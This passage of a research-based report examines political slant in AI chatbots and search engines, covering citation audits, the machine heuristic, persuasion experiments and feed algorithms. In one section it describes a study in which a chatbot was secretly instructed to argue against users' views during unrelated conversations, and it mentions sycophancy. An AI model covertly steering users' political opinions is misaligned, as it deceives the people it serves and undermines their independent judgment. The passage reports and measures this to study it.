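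Web search also made the language less cautious, which on a disputed question can make one economist's estimate read like an established fact. With search switched on, tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up a 40% smaller share of GPT-4o-mini's text. Their share was 60% smaller in AI Overviews than in GPT-4o-mini's text without search, but AI Overviews also use a different model, so search may not be the only cause. Huang and colleagues write that confident language was preserved, which is slightly too strong. Words such as "always" and "never" also became rarer, by about 30% in GPT-4o-mini with search and 50% in AI Overviews, though tentative words declined more.

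To see how faithfully the answers reflected the cited pages, the researchers split answers to 1,100 questions per system into single factual statements. A language model then estimated how likely each cited page was to support each statement. In AI Overviews, support from social media and forum pages was 22 percentage points lower than from the average page cited in the same answer. Support was 14 points lower for pages with a negative tone and 5 points higher for Wikipedia. An AI Overview can therefore cite a Reddit thread but use very little of it. If opponents of a rent cap wrote angrier pages than its supporters, the lower reliance on negative pages could tilt a summary toward the supporters even if the model had no political preference.

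Some of the unevenness may come from the method. The researchers scored each page's support by its single best-matching passage, which favors long pages because they have more passages to match. When they averaged over all passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages almost disappeared. Wikipedia articles are often long and forum posts short, so the effects found for them might shrink as well. The measure also doesn't show whether a neglected page deserved more attention, since a good summary would ignore a bad forum post.

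### Attaching the citations

Citations in AI search answers usually give little more than a site's name, so readers may not learn that a source is partisan. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 partisan sites that resemble local news, six on the left and six on the right. Its analysts published the audit in Politico in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the text mentioned a partisan site and no other source, though more links may have followed the text.

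The share of answers that cited such a site ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. With an equal number of prompts per chatbot, that is 17 and 7 of 24 answers, so small differences between the chatbots in the middle mean little. The left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and the right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, which suggests that the chatbots' choice of sources partly depends on how much text is available.

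The prompts involved these particular sites, so 48.2% is not an estimate for election questions in general. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem. It sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings next to the sources in ChatGPT and Gemini (NewsGuard, 2026), and in June it launched its own news chatbot. The missing labels are still the most convincing part of the audit, because the choice of prompts can't easily explain why only one of 168 answers included a disclosure.

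### A vetted collection or the open web

One way to keep such sites out is to let the model search only vetted texts. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open web search. Iceland was about to hold a referendum in August 2026 on whether to resume talks on joining the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions about the EU twice, once using about 670 articles by a University of Iceland information service and once using the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers.

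The reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers they read, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. In their written comments, they most often complained that a page came from a partisan outlet or was an opinion piece. The answers with these sources did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read or whether they addressed the question, so a reader could not have spotted the problem from the prose. The figure for the vetted articles was 6%, but it is not comparable because reviewers could object to those articles only for being out of date.

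The weakness of the vetted collection was that it produced an answer in only 48.5% of reviews, compared with 91.5% for the open web. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they did not cover a question, the model's reply usually stated this. Reviewers considered 87% of the answers it did produce publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% for the web. For a public service in the middle of a referendum campaign, admitting that it has no material is probably better than citing a partisan blog, but people who get that reply half the time will go elsewhere.

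Listing trusted sites in the prompt was a poor substitute for giving the model a vetted collection. It raised the share of citations to those sites only from 12% to 21%. DeVerna and colleagues also found that web search improved fact-checking only moderately, while access to summaries of articles by the fact-checking organization PolitiFact more than tripled the models' average score. That comparison favors the vetted collection, because the summaries included the verdicts that the models had to reproduce.

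A vetted collection can also have a slant, because someone has to choose what goes into it. In the Icelandic study, the reviewers' views may have affected which sources they called untrustworthy. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that experts on the EU may be seen as favoring it, and one of the most heavily criticized outlets was a broadcaster that openly opposes the EU. The broadcaster may well be unreliable, but the study cannot fully separate that from the reviewers' possible disagreement with its views.

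Einarsson and colleagues also found that small technical changes can alter the slant of the sources. In the main test, the Icelandic news outlets cited had audiences to the right of the population, and RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, was never cited. Within days, the researchers ran the same questions again with the same model and nearly the same prompt, but had it return its citations in a fixed format. The lean disappeared, and RÚV received 50 citations. The results of auditing one version of a chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to another version with the same name.

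### Why an outlet's reputation is a poor guide to an answer

Most of these studies score an answer by the outlets it cites, which is quick and works for thousands of answers at once. But an answer that cites the Guardian only for the date of an election gets a left-leaning score, even though the date has no political slant. An answer can also get a neutral score despite containing a one-sided quotation, if the quotation comes from a news agency widely rated as neutral.

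A single score for a whole news site would treat its reporting and its opinion pieces alike. The Icelandic reviewers objected eight times to pages from Vísir, a mainstream news site that most of the public considers independent. Every page they called untrustworthy was an opinion piece written by a member of the public, not by Vísir's newsroom.

The scores measure different things. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the outlet itself, while DeVerna and colleagues scored outlets by the politics of the people who shared their pages. A newspaper with mostly liberal readers can still report a budget vote fairly. New sites may have no score. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site aimed at the state's Senate race, registered its web address in May 2026, less than six months before the election.

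Counting citations by outlet can give the opposite result from counting them by subject. If left-leaning newspapers write constantly about the radical right, a list of their articles leans left when counted by outlet and right when counted by mentions. This may be why Damião and colleagues found so much attention to the right in search results, while studies based on outlets usually find a lean to the left.

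Einarsson and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers also judge the balance of the whole answer, because an answer can present only one side even when each source is reliable and quoted accurately. For example, an answer on rent caps could quote three respected newspapers correctly but include only the landlords' case.

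## Why slanted answers pass as neutral, and how far they move opinion

If a landlords' newsletter ran an article on rent caps that left out the tenants' case, most readers would expect the slant and allow for it. The same account from a chatbot can pass as impartial. This has to do with what people believe about machines and how the answer looks on the screen.

### The machine heuristic

Many people assume that a machine has no emotions or interests, and so no reason to distort the truth. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies the psychology of media at Penn State, calls this rule of thumb the machine heuristic. In *Machine Heuristic* (2019), he and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people make airline reservations through an agent that was either a machine or a human. People gave their credit card details more readily to the machine, but Penn State reports that the kind of agent mattered only to those who already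 believed machines were superior.

Sundar thinks people trust machines because they assume that machines don't gossip or plan to use anyone's data illegally. He warns that the people who build and run the machines could exploit this trust. The warning also applies to opinions, because even if a chatbot has nothing to gain from a rent cap, the people who wrote its training text or system prompt may have something to gain. But an experiment about credit cards cannot show that people make the same assumption when they ask about politics, and later studies of chatbots have had mixed results.

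### One answer with no rival in view

Some months before ChatGPT came out, Shah and Bender (2022) objected in *Situating Search* to proposals, mainly from Google, to turn search engines into "domain experts" that answer questions directly instead of finding documents.

People often don't know exactly what they need when they begin a search. Shah explains in a Route Fifty article (2023) that by looking through results, they learn what is available, change their question and sometimes find something useful by accident. Someone who searches for "do rent caps work" might notice that some cities exempt new buildings and others don't, and realize that the better question is which kind of cap works. A direct answer about rent caps in general gives them no chance to notice this.

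In an interview with the University of Washington (2022), Bender described a direct answer that led to a long wait on hold for a nurse, who couldn't help because Bender's friend was on the wrong medical plan. She said a page of links would quickly have shown that there were different plans. On a disputed question, a direct answer may similarly leave out a whole side of the argument.

The conversational format may make the problem worse. Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that talking to a machine suggests that it understands her, so she will interpret its responses in that light. Shah added that people already trust search results uncritically and that natural language makes this "more pronounced".

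In 2022 Shah and Bender objected that language models gave no sources. Many AI search tools now attach several to each answer, which partly meets the objection. But readers get the missing range of views only if they open the links, and CNTI found in interviews that few people do so every time.

### An even tone with links attached

A newspaper column usually carries the writer's name, a heading such as "Opinion" and a few words that show where the writer stands, but a chatbot's answer often has none of these. It can present an economist's estimate and a lobby group's claim in the same calm tone, as if one well-informed and disinterested person had written both.

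Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, connect the apparent objectivity of such tools with what the feminist scholar Donna Haraway called the "god trick", which is presenting a particular view as if it came from nowhere. Haraway argued that all knowledge comes from particular people in a particular time and place. For a chatbot, those people include the writers of the training text, the workers who rated its answers and the employees who wrote its system prompt.

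Calm prose also makes a slant hard to spot. In the Icelandic study, readers could not have told from the writing which answers relied on questionable sources.

The way text appears on the screen may also make answers seem more neutral. Researchers in Germany showed people a conversation about sunscreen either all at once or line by line, with typing indicators. People rated the source as more objective when the text appeared gradually, perhaps because a quick reply seems to leave less time to make up something misleading.

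Citations may reassure people less than the CNTI interviews suggest. When 66 people rated political answers from conservative, moderate and liberal chatbots, with and without citations, the citations made no significant difference to their trust. They placed more trust in answers that were moderate or matched their own views. With so few people, the survey could easily have missed a small effect. Links may also reassure people mainly on subjects where they have no opinion yet.

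### What users say about bias in chatbots

CNTI's interviewees disagreed about whether chatbots are biased. One American said chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information, which is nearly a textbook statement of the machine heuristic. An Indian interviewee called them "nothing but a library". Another used Perplexity to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. But one interviewee called chatbots a "black box" and worried that they might promote products without disclosing a financial interest.

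Neither group knew much about how the systems work. Many of the Indian interviewees used chatbots to avoid mainstream media bias, although the models were trained largely on text that those media published.

Interviewees mostly checked an answer when it contradicted what they already thought or when a mistake would have serious consequences. One interviewee, for example, checked whether ChatGPT's answers about gold matched their own thinking. Users will therefore rarely check an answer that is slanted toward their own views, and people also tend to call a chatbot objective when it agrees with them. The most common way to check was to ask a second chatbot, which can catch an invented fact but is a poor test for slant, because chatbots from competing companies often lean the same way.

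The interviewees were also more forgiving of chatbots than of journalists. Well over half had received wrong information from a chatbot at least once, but they corrected the chatbot and kept using it. They had no such patience with news articles, which they could not correct.

Hobbs and colleagues surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, about using chatbots for advice on relationships, mental health and sexual health. Some LGBTQ+ participants felt that a chatbot might be less biased against them than the people they knew offline. That may well be true for someone with hostile relatives, even if the chatbot has biases of its own. As a group, though, the LGBTQ+ participants reported using chatbots for such advice less than the others did, and some gave sycophancy as a reason.

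### Trust depends on the alternative

In *Investigating perceived trust and utility of balanced news chatbots*, Dubey, Ketelaar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could appeal to people who believe in conspiracy theories. They built Infobot, a program far simpler than ChatGPT. It offered eight headlines about climate change in random order and showed a summary of each article the user picked. Four articles gave mainstream views, two described a secret plot, and two opposed alarm about the climate.

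The researchers compared 84 Americans who strongly believed in conspiracy theories with 93 who did not. The believers trusted Infobot more and were keener to use such a tool again, according to Dolan (2026), in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust*. The researchers had expected them to trust it less. The two groups did not differ much in their views on global warming, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people, grouped by belief in climate conspiracy theories, and got the same result.

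This is weak evidence for the machine heuristic, because nobody in either study saw the same headlines from a human editor or on an ordinary website. The believers may have responded more to the selection of headlines than to the fact that a machine made it. Infobot gave their views the same space as mainstream science, which newspapers rarely do. Even though they trusted Infobot, believers in the first study spent significantly less time on the mainstream summaries than on the alternative ones.

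Infobot's neutrality meant treating both sides equally rather than following the evidence. Dubey acknowledged to Dolan that balance on an issue like climate change "is not a neutral act in itself". Equal treatment made the chatbot appealing, but it could also lend support to misinformation.

The German researchers compared a chatbot with a human, which the Infobot studies had not done. In February 2024, they asked 1,059 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Everyone read equivalent information, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a human scientist. People rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy, with trustworthiness scores of 5.64 for the scientist and 5.11 for the chatbot on a seven-point scale. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would seem more objective and therefore more trustworthy.

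So people do not always consider machines more objective than humans. But the gap was only about half a point, and ChatAI still scored well above the middle of the scale. The participants read a prepared conversation about an uncontroversial product, at a time when chatbots were less familiar than they are now.

All these findings make sense if people judge a chatbot against the source they would otherwise use. They would probably trust it less than a professor with relevant expertise, but more than a news channel they already distrust. Research on automated content moderation supports this explanation, because people who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines.

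A machine may have an advantage in political persuasion, where the alternative is often a person from the other party. In experiments by Zakary Tormala and Louise Lu, people read arguments against their own views. They were more open to the arguments when they thought an AI had written them, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*. They were also more willing to share the arguments and felt less animosity toward the other side.

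### Warnings about political bias

If a chatbot persuades people partly because it seems neutral, damage to that appearance should make it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each held at least one of six beliefs that orthodox economists reject, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) tried to talk each person out of one such belief, with instructions to be persuasive but truthful.

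Before the conversation, the researchers showed different groups different messages:

- The control group saw only a waiting screen.
- One group read that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, without any mention of a direction.
- Another group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed.
- The last group read the same warning about the training data, plus a few facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photo of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

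All the facts about Altman were true. Republicans, for example, read about his donations to Democrats, while Democrats read about the million dollars he gave to President Trump's inaugural fund.

In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points in the group that also read about Altman, so the warning removed 28% of the persuasive effect, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. On its own, the warning about training data removed 23%. The general message about bias made no detectable difference.

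Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those given the strongest warning. In the transcripts, people wrote more and argued back more after the strongest warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison had thought that people might instead stop paying attention to a chatbot they considered biased.

Most of ChatGPT's persuasive effect remained even after the strongest warning, so appearing neutral is only part of what makes it persuasive. The effect of a warning also depended little on its accuracy. Democrats and Republicans used the same model, but Democrats read that its training data leaned right and Republicans read that it leaned left. Both warnings reduced the model's persuasive effect, with no significant difference between the parties. In this experiment, the warnings also made people more likely to keep beliefs that most economists consider wrong.

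Merely telling people that an AI wrote a text has much less effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a short argument written by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, others read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest got no information about the author.

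The arguments raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone in the AI group believed theirs. Support rose about one point less in the AI group than in the human-expert group, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The only sign of an effect was among older people, whose support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. In a separate experiment with 3,861 people, an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate but did not change support for the policy.

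These results are compatible with those of DiGiuseppe and Robison. A label such as "written by AI" doesn't help readers judge which way the text leans, and those who assume that machines are objective (the machine heuristic) may even find it reassuring. By contrast, a warning that the training data favors the opposing party gives readers a side to argue against. The general message about bias in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was as ineffective as the labels. So was a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown, which the German researchers tested in an earlier experiment with 508 people. It had no significant effect on trust, and 55% of the participants answered incorrectly when asked whether they had seen it.

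The comparison is imperfect because Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people feel strongly about and used a single written message instead of a conversation. They also collected their data in July 2024, when people had less experience with AI.

### Slant that nobody asked for

In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to change people's minds. Without that instruction, a chatbot's answers can still be slanted. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An accurate but slanted answer fits neither description well, because the reader can inspect the reasons it gives but not the ones it leaves out.

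Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, measured how such answers affect opinions. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and about student protests in 1968 that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o had written without political instructions, from a liberal viewpoint, or from a conservative viewpoint. All the versions were factually accurate.

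Afterward, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal):

| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, conservative viewpoint | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal viewpoint | 3.67 |

The summaries GPT-4o wrote without political instructions moved opinion by 0.10 points compared with Wikipedia. This is 0.14 standard deviations, or about a seventh of the typical spread in people's answers, and about half the effect of the deliberately liberal version. Shu and colleagues describe the difference as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one. This makes it sound larger than it is, because both averages lie close to the midpoint between "moderate" and "somewhat liberal", one on each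 side.

The evidence for this small effect is also thin. When the researchers looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect in any group. Smaller groups make effects harder to detect, but a further analysis gave moderate evidence of no effect in each group. The main experiment covered only two events, both protests, and people gave their opinions right after reading. In additional tests, GPT-4o tended to write liberal summaries of other events, including protests against unions, but the researchers did not report how readers reacted to those.

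Wikipedia is a reasonable standard of comparison, but it isn't perfectly neutral. The experiment shows that people who read GPT-4o's accounts ended up slightly to the left of those who read Wikipedia's, but it doesn't show which accounts were fairer. In either case, as Karell points out in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Wikipedia is open about how people edit its entries, while the development of chatbots is opaque.

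### Eight weeks of covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to push a political view. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, they randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

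For one group, the system prompt instructed the chatbot to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks. At the end, people in one of those two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

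The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as if it were a ballot proposal for a payment of $1,500 a month. On that measure, covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero, since its margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7. Across all three questions, the covert effect was barely statistically significant.

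One reason for the small effect is that basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered the subject. It came up in about 3.4% of conversations.

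The rarity of the covert arguments does not fully explain their small effect. Even among people who received them because of the changed instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered many openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, yet their opinions moved no further. The arguments were also short. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Length probably matters because it leaves room for evidence. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a test of 19 language models on more than 700 political issues in which the models' persuasiveness came from a high density of factual claims.

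People who got the covert arguments were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to say that the chatbot felt biased and was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Because they knew they were in a study, they may have been more alert than people using chatbots outside a study.

The chatbot also followed instructions to argue for basic income more often than instructions to argue against it. It brought up the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per person when told to argue for it, and in 1.8 when told to argue against it. Even when arguing against basic income, it often acknowledged the benefits first. Similarly, none of the six models in the Swedish test argued mostly against any proposal. Apparently, a system prompt doesn't fully override a model's existing tendencies.

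This experiment is a good test of secret propaganda but a less direct test of ordinary slant, because the covert arguments were asides in conversations about something else. When someone asks whether rents should be capped, the slant can affect the whole answer, and the user is paying attention to the subject. A smaller experiment that Velez and colleagues ran before the main one comes closer to this. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for history summaries, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question people have asked may therefore move them several times as much as occasional asides, though much less than a conversation designed to persuade them.

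### Whether small effects add up

A small effect on each person can matter if it moves enough people in the same direction. Suppose a slant shared by all chatbots changed the vote of one in a hundred people who ask them about an election. If 8% of adults ask, as in the Pew survey of October 2026, the slant would change 8 votes per 10,000 adults, assuming everyone who asks votes. If 40% ask, as the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found, it would change 40. Either shift could decide a very close race but would not change the result of most others.

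Even one in a hundred may be too high for a major election. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more polarized issues. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose opinions are hardest to change. Such conversations are also rare. According to Anthropic figures they cite, about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote.

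The direction of the slant matters as much as its size. Political ads from rival campaigns partly cancel out, but when most chatbots lean the same way, fewer lean the other way to offset them. Sycophancy could instead push the two sides further apart without changing the average opinion.

Small effects could also build up in the same person over time, though the limited evidence so far is against this. In weekly surveys over eight weeks, Velez and colleagues saw no sign that the effect was growing. It seemed largest among people whose last chance for the subject to come up was within a day of the final survey, which suggests that the effect fades, although this comparison was not randomized. But participants saw only two or three short arguments in those eight weeks. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every day for five years will read far more, and no experiment has lasted that long.

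Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, even though frontier models now outperform champion debaters and professional canvassers in experiments. This is a reason to doubt that campaigns are already changing many votes with chatbots, but a weaker reason to doubt the effect of a slant shared by all the popular chatbots. Researchers would have few comparable people who hadn't been exposed to that slant, and a gradual change in opinion could have many other causes.

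The effect of a slanted answer depends on what the person would have read instead. The Carnegie Endowment makes this point about AI persuasion in general and describes an experiment in which chatbots improved people's political knowledge as much as Google Search did. Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, but many people do not get their political information from an encyclopedia. A voter whose only other source on rent caps is a landlords' newsletter could be better informed after reading an answer that slants mildly toward tenants.

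## How search engines and feeds reinforce what people already think

Many people would use a search engine or read their social media feed instead of asking a chatbot about rent caps. Researchers have studied search engines and feeds for much longer than chatbots, and both can make people more certain of what they already thought.

A search can reinforce what someone already thinks in three ways. A tenant who favors rent caps may search for "rent caps", get a mixed page of links and choose the one from the tenants' union, which is called selective exposure. She may instead type "how rent caps protect tenants" and get pages about protection, as her landlord would if he typed the same words. Or the search engine may use her earlier clicks to rank the tenants' union higher for her than for her landlord, even when both type "rent caps".

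The term "filter bubble" fits only the last case, personalization, though people often use it for all of this. Switching personalization off would not change what the tenant clicks on or how she words her searches.

### The filter bubble claim

The internet activist Eli Pariser popularized the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that websites learn what each person likes and show them more of it, so people end up with separate views of the world that they did not knowingly choose. For this to reinforce opinions, algorithms must show people more material they agree with than they would otherwise see, and the extra material must affect what they think.

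An early test on Facebook found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to determine whether they saw views they disagreed with. But Quartz points out that the researchers worked for Facebook.

Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed*, tested the claim for Google by comparing the links it showed people with the links those people chose to visit. According to Northeastern University, they analyzed 102,114 search results from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, both US election years. They rated how partisan each news source was by which side's supporters tended to share it.

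People's politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how much partisan and unreliable news Google showed them, but a more consistent one with the links they followed. In both years studied, people visited more partisan news than Google had shown them. Unreliable news was also less common in Google's results than among the links people followed, and the gap was largest for people on the strong right, according to Nature Asia.

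This is good evidence against a strong filter bubble in Google's news results, but the search engine did show some people highly partisan and unreliable sources. The ratings also apply to whole sources, so a page on caffeine's risks and one on its benefits would get the same rating if both came from the same medical website.

### How people word their searches

Between the US election in November 2020 and the inauguration in January, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for "Biden won" or "Biden win". *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) uses this example to introduce 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total. Leung and Urminsky call a search "directionally narrow" if its wording leans toward one answer.

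To find out how common such searches are, they asked 768 people what they believed about six topics, then what search term they would use to learn more about each. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Most terms didn't lean either way, and the share of narrow terms ranged from 9% for future crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of the coronavirus. Terms tended to lean the way the person already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

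The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed. The correlation remained when Leung and Urminsky left those 8% out, so people probably often do this unintentionally, although some of the others may not have wanted to admit it.

Search engines are designed to return the pages most relevant to the query. Suppose Ben suspects that coffee is bad for him and searches for "caffeine health risks". He reads about insomnia and a racing heart. Carla, who thinks coffee is good for her, searches for "caffeine health benefits" and reads about the advantages. A page that weighed the risks against the benefits might be more useful to either of them, but it matches their queries less closely. Both find support for what they already believed, even if Google has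 no data about them.

Ben and Carla disagreed before they searched, so they would probably have disagreed after any search. To isolate the effect of the search terms, Leung and Urminsky assigned them at random to people, who entered them into Google and then rated caffeine's effect on health on a seven-point scale where higher meant healthier. The average rating was 3.51 among those who had searched for risks, 5.06 among those who had searched for benefits, and 4.43 among those whose search term covered both.

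Opposite search terms also led people to different beliefs on the five other topics. The gap ranged from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for whether nuclear energy is good or bad. To test whether the search terms themselves influenced people, Leung and Urminsky showed 251 others the same balanced results under three different caffeine search terms. Beliefs did not differ by search term, so the results must have caused the gap.

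The search can also affect what people do. In a Dutch laboratory, 346 students searched for either the risks or the benefits of caffeine and then picked an energy drink to take home. Of those who read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who read about risks.

These experiments exaggerate the everyday effect because they gave nearly everyone a one-sided search term. In a more realistic study, 751 people wrote their own searches about caffeine, but half of them were then given "caffeine health benefits and risks" to use instead. Among people who used their own term, a one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterward, compared with 0.55 points among those who used the broad term. The broad term reduced the influence of earlier beliefs, but most of that influence remained.

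### The same effect with ChatGPT and Bing

Leung and Urminsky also showed 774 people replies that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had written to one-sided queries such as "nuclear energy is good". The replies also mentioned the other side; the one about caffeine's benefits, for example, warned that too much can cause insomnia and muscle tremors. People's beliefs still differed in the direction of the query on all four topics tested, by about half a standard deviation for gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy.

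A sentence acknowledging the other side therefore did not cancel the effect of a one-sided question. But participants read a prepared reply from a model that is now very old, and they could not ask follow-up questions.

Microsoft's AI-powered Bing, which ran on GPT-4, sometimes made one-sided queries more neutral before searching. It turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and "gas prices will go up" into "gas prices prediction". But it did not do this consistently, and the effect appeared again for caffeine in a study of 296 people. When an AI search tool writes its own queries, it can evidently widen a search as well as narrow it.

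### Broader results or more careful users

One possible remedy is to get people to search better. Leung and Urminsky had some of 130 participants do a second caffeine search, to see whether the first would make them notice what was missing. The second search didn't weaken the link between initial and final beliefs, which correlated at 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one, a difference that could be due to chance.

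A more pointed prompt worked better. Before searching for either the risks or the benefits of caffeine, half of 431 people had to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This reduced the gap in beliefs between the two search groups from 1.67 points to 0.87. Young (2025) overstates the findings in *Your search engine queries also maintain your online echo chamber* by writing that only changing the algorithm worked, since this prompt removed about half the effect.

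The other remedy is to change the results people receive. Leung and Urminsky built a search engine that could secretly add results for a broader query to the user's own results, or replace them. In one study, 193 people used it to research caffeine. Some got the ordinary Google results for their own search, while others got those results alternating with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The mixed list raised the average rating of caffeine from 4.22 to 4.72. In another study, 770 people looked up how thinking abilities change with age, and broader results raised the average rating from 3.28 to 3.88, toward a more positive view of aging.

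They got a similar result with two versions of a chatbot built on ChatGPT. They instructed the narrow version to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the broad version to give a balanced answer with pros, cons and several perspectives. Both kept to about 250 words. Among 793 people who asked about age and mental abilities, the average belief was 3.40 with the narrow version and 3.98 with the broad one.

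In all these studies, people rated the broader results or answers as no less useful or relevant, which is encouraging for companies that might fear losing users. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

Broadening the search has a clear practical advantage over prompting, because it shows Ben the pages that a prompt would only have him imagine. It also works for people who ignore prompts or don't realize that a search leans one way. But Leung and Urminsky never compared the two remedies in the same study, and they measured success differently. For the prompt, they measured how far apart the beliefs of people with opposite search terms ended up. For the broader results, they mostly measured whether the average belief moved, and a more positive average is not necessarily more accurate.

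Broader results can also be irrelevant or harmful. Someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need its height. For a question such as where Barack Obama was born, a broader search could introduce a conspiracy theory to people who weren't looking for one, though it might make the theory less prominent for people who were. Leung and Urminsky mostly chose topics where people can change their minds fairly easily, and they expect weaker effects on polarized topics.

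### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

People do not have to type a query to see a feed. An algorithm ranks posts from their friends and from the pages and groups they follow, so feeds can be personalized more than search results.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from sources that shared their politics and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The rest came from sources near the middle. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Most people therefore saw far more posts from their own side than from the other, but few saw posts almost entirely from their own side.

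These figures do not show how much of the imbalance came from the algorithm. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this by showing some users the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months around the 2020 election and included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

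*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of posts on Facebook with the algorithm and 48.1% without it. The algorithm also slightly raised the share from the opposing side, from 18.7% to 20.7%, and reduced the share from the middle. It tilted feeds toward the user's own side, but most of the tilt came from the friends, pages and groups people had chosen.

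People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and dislike of the other party (affective polarization) did not change significantly.

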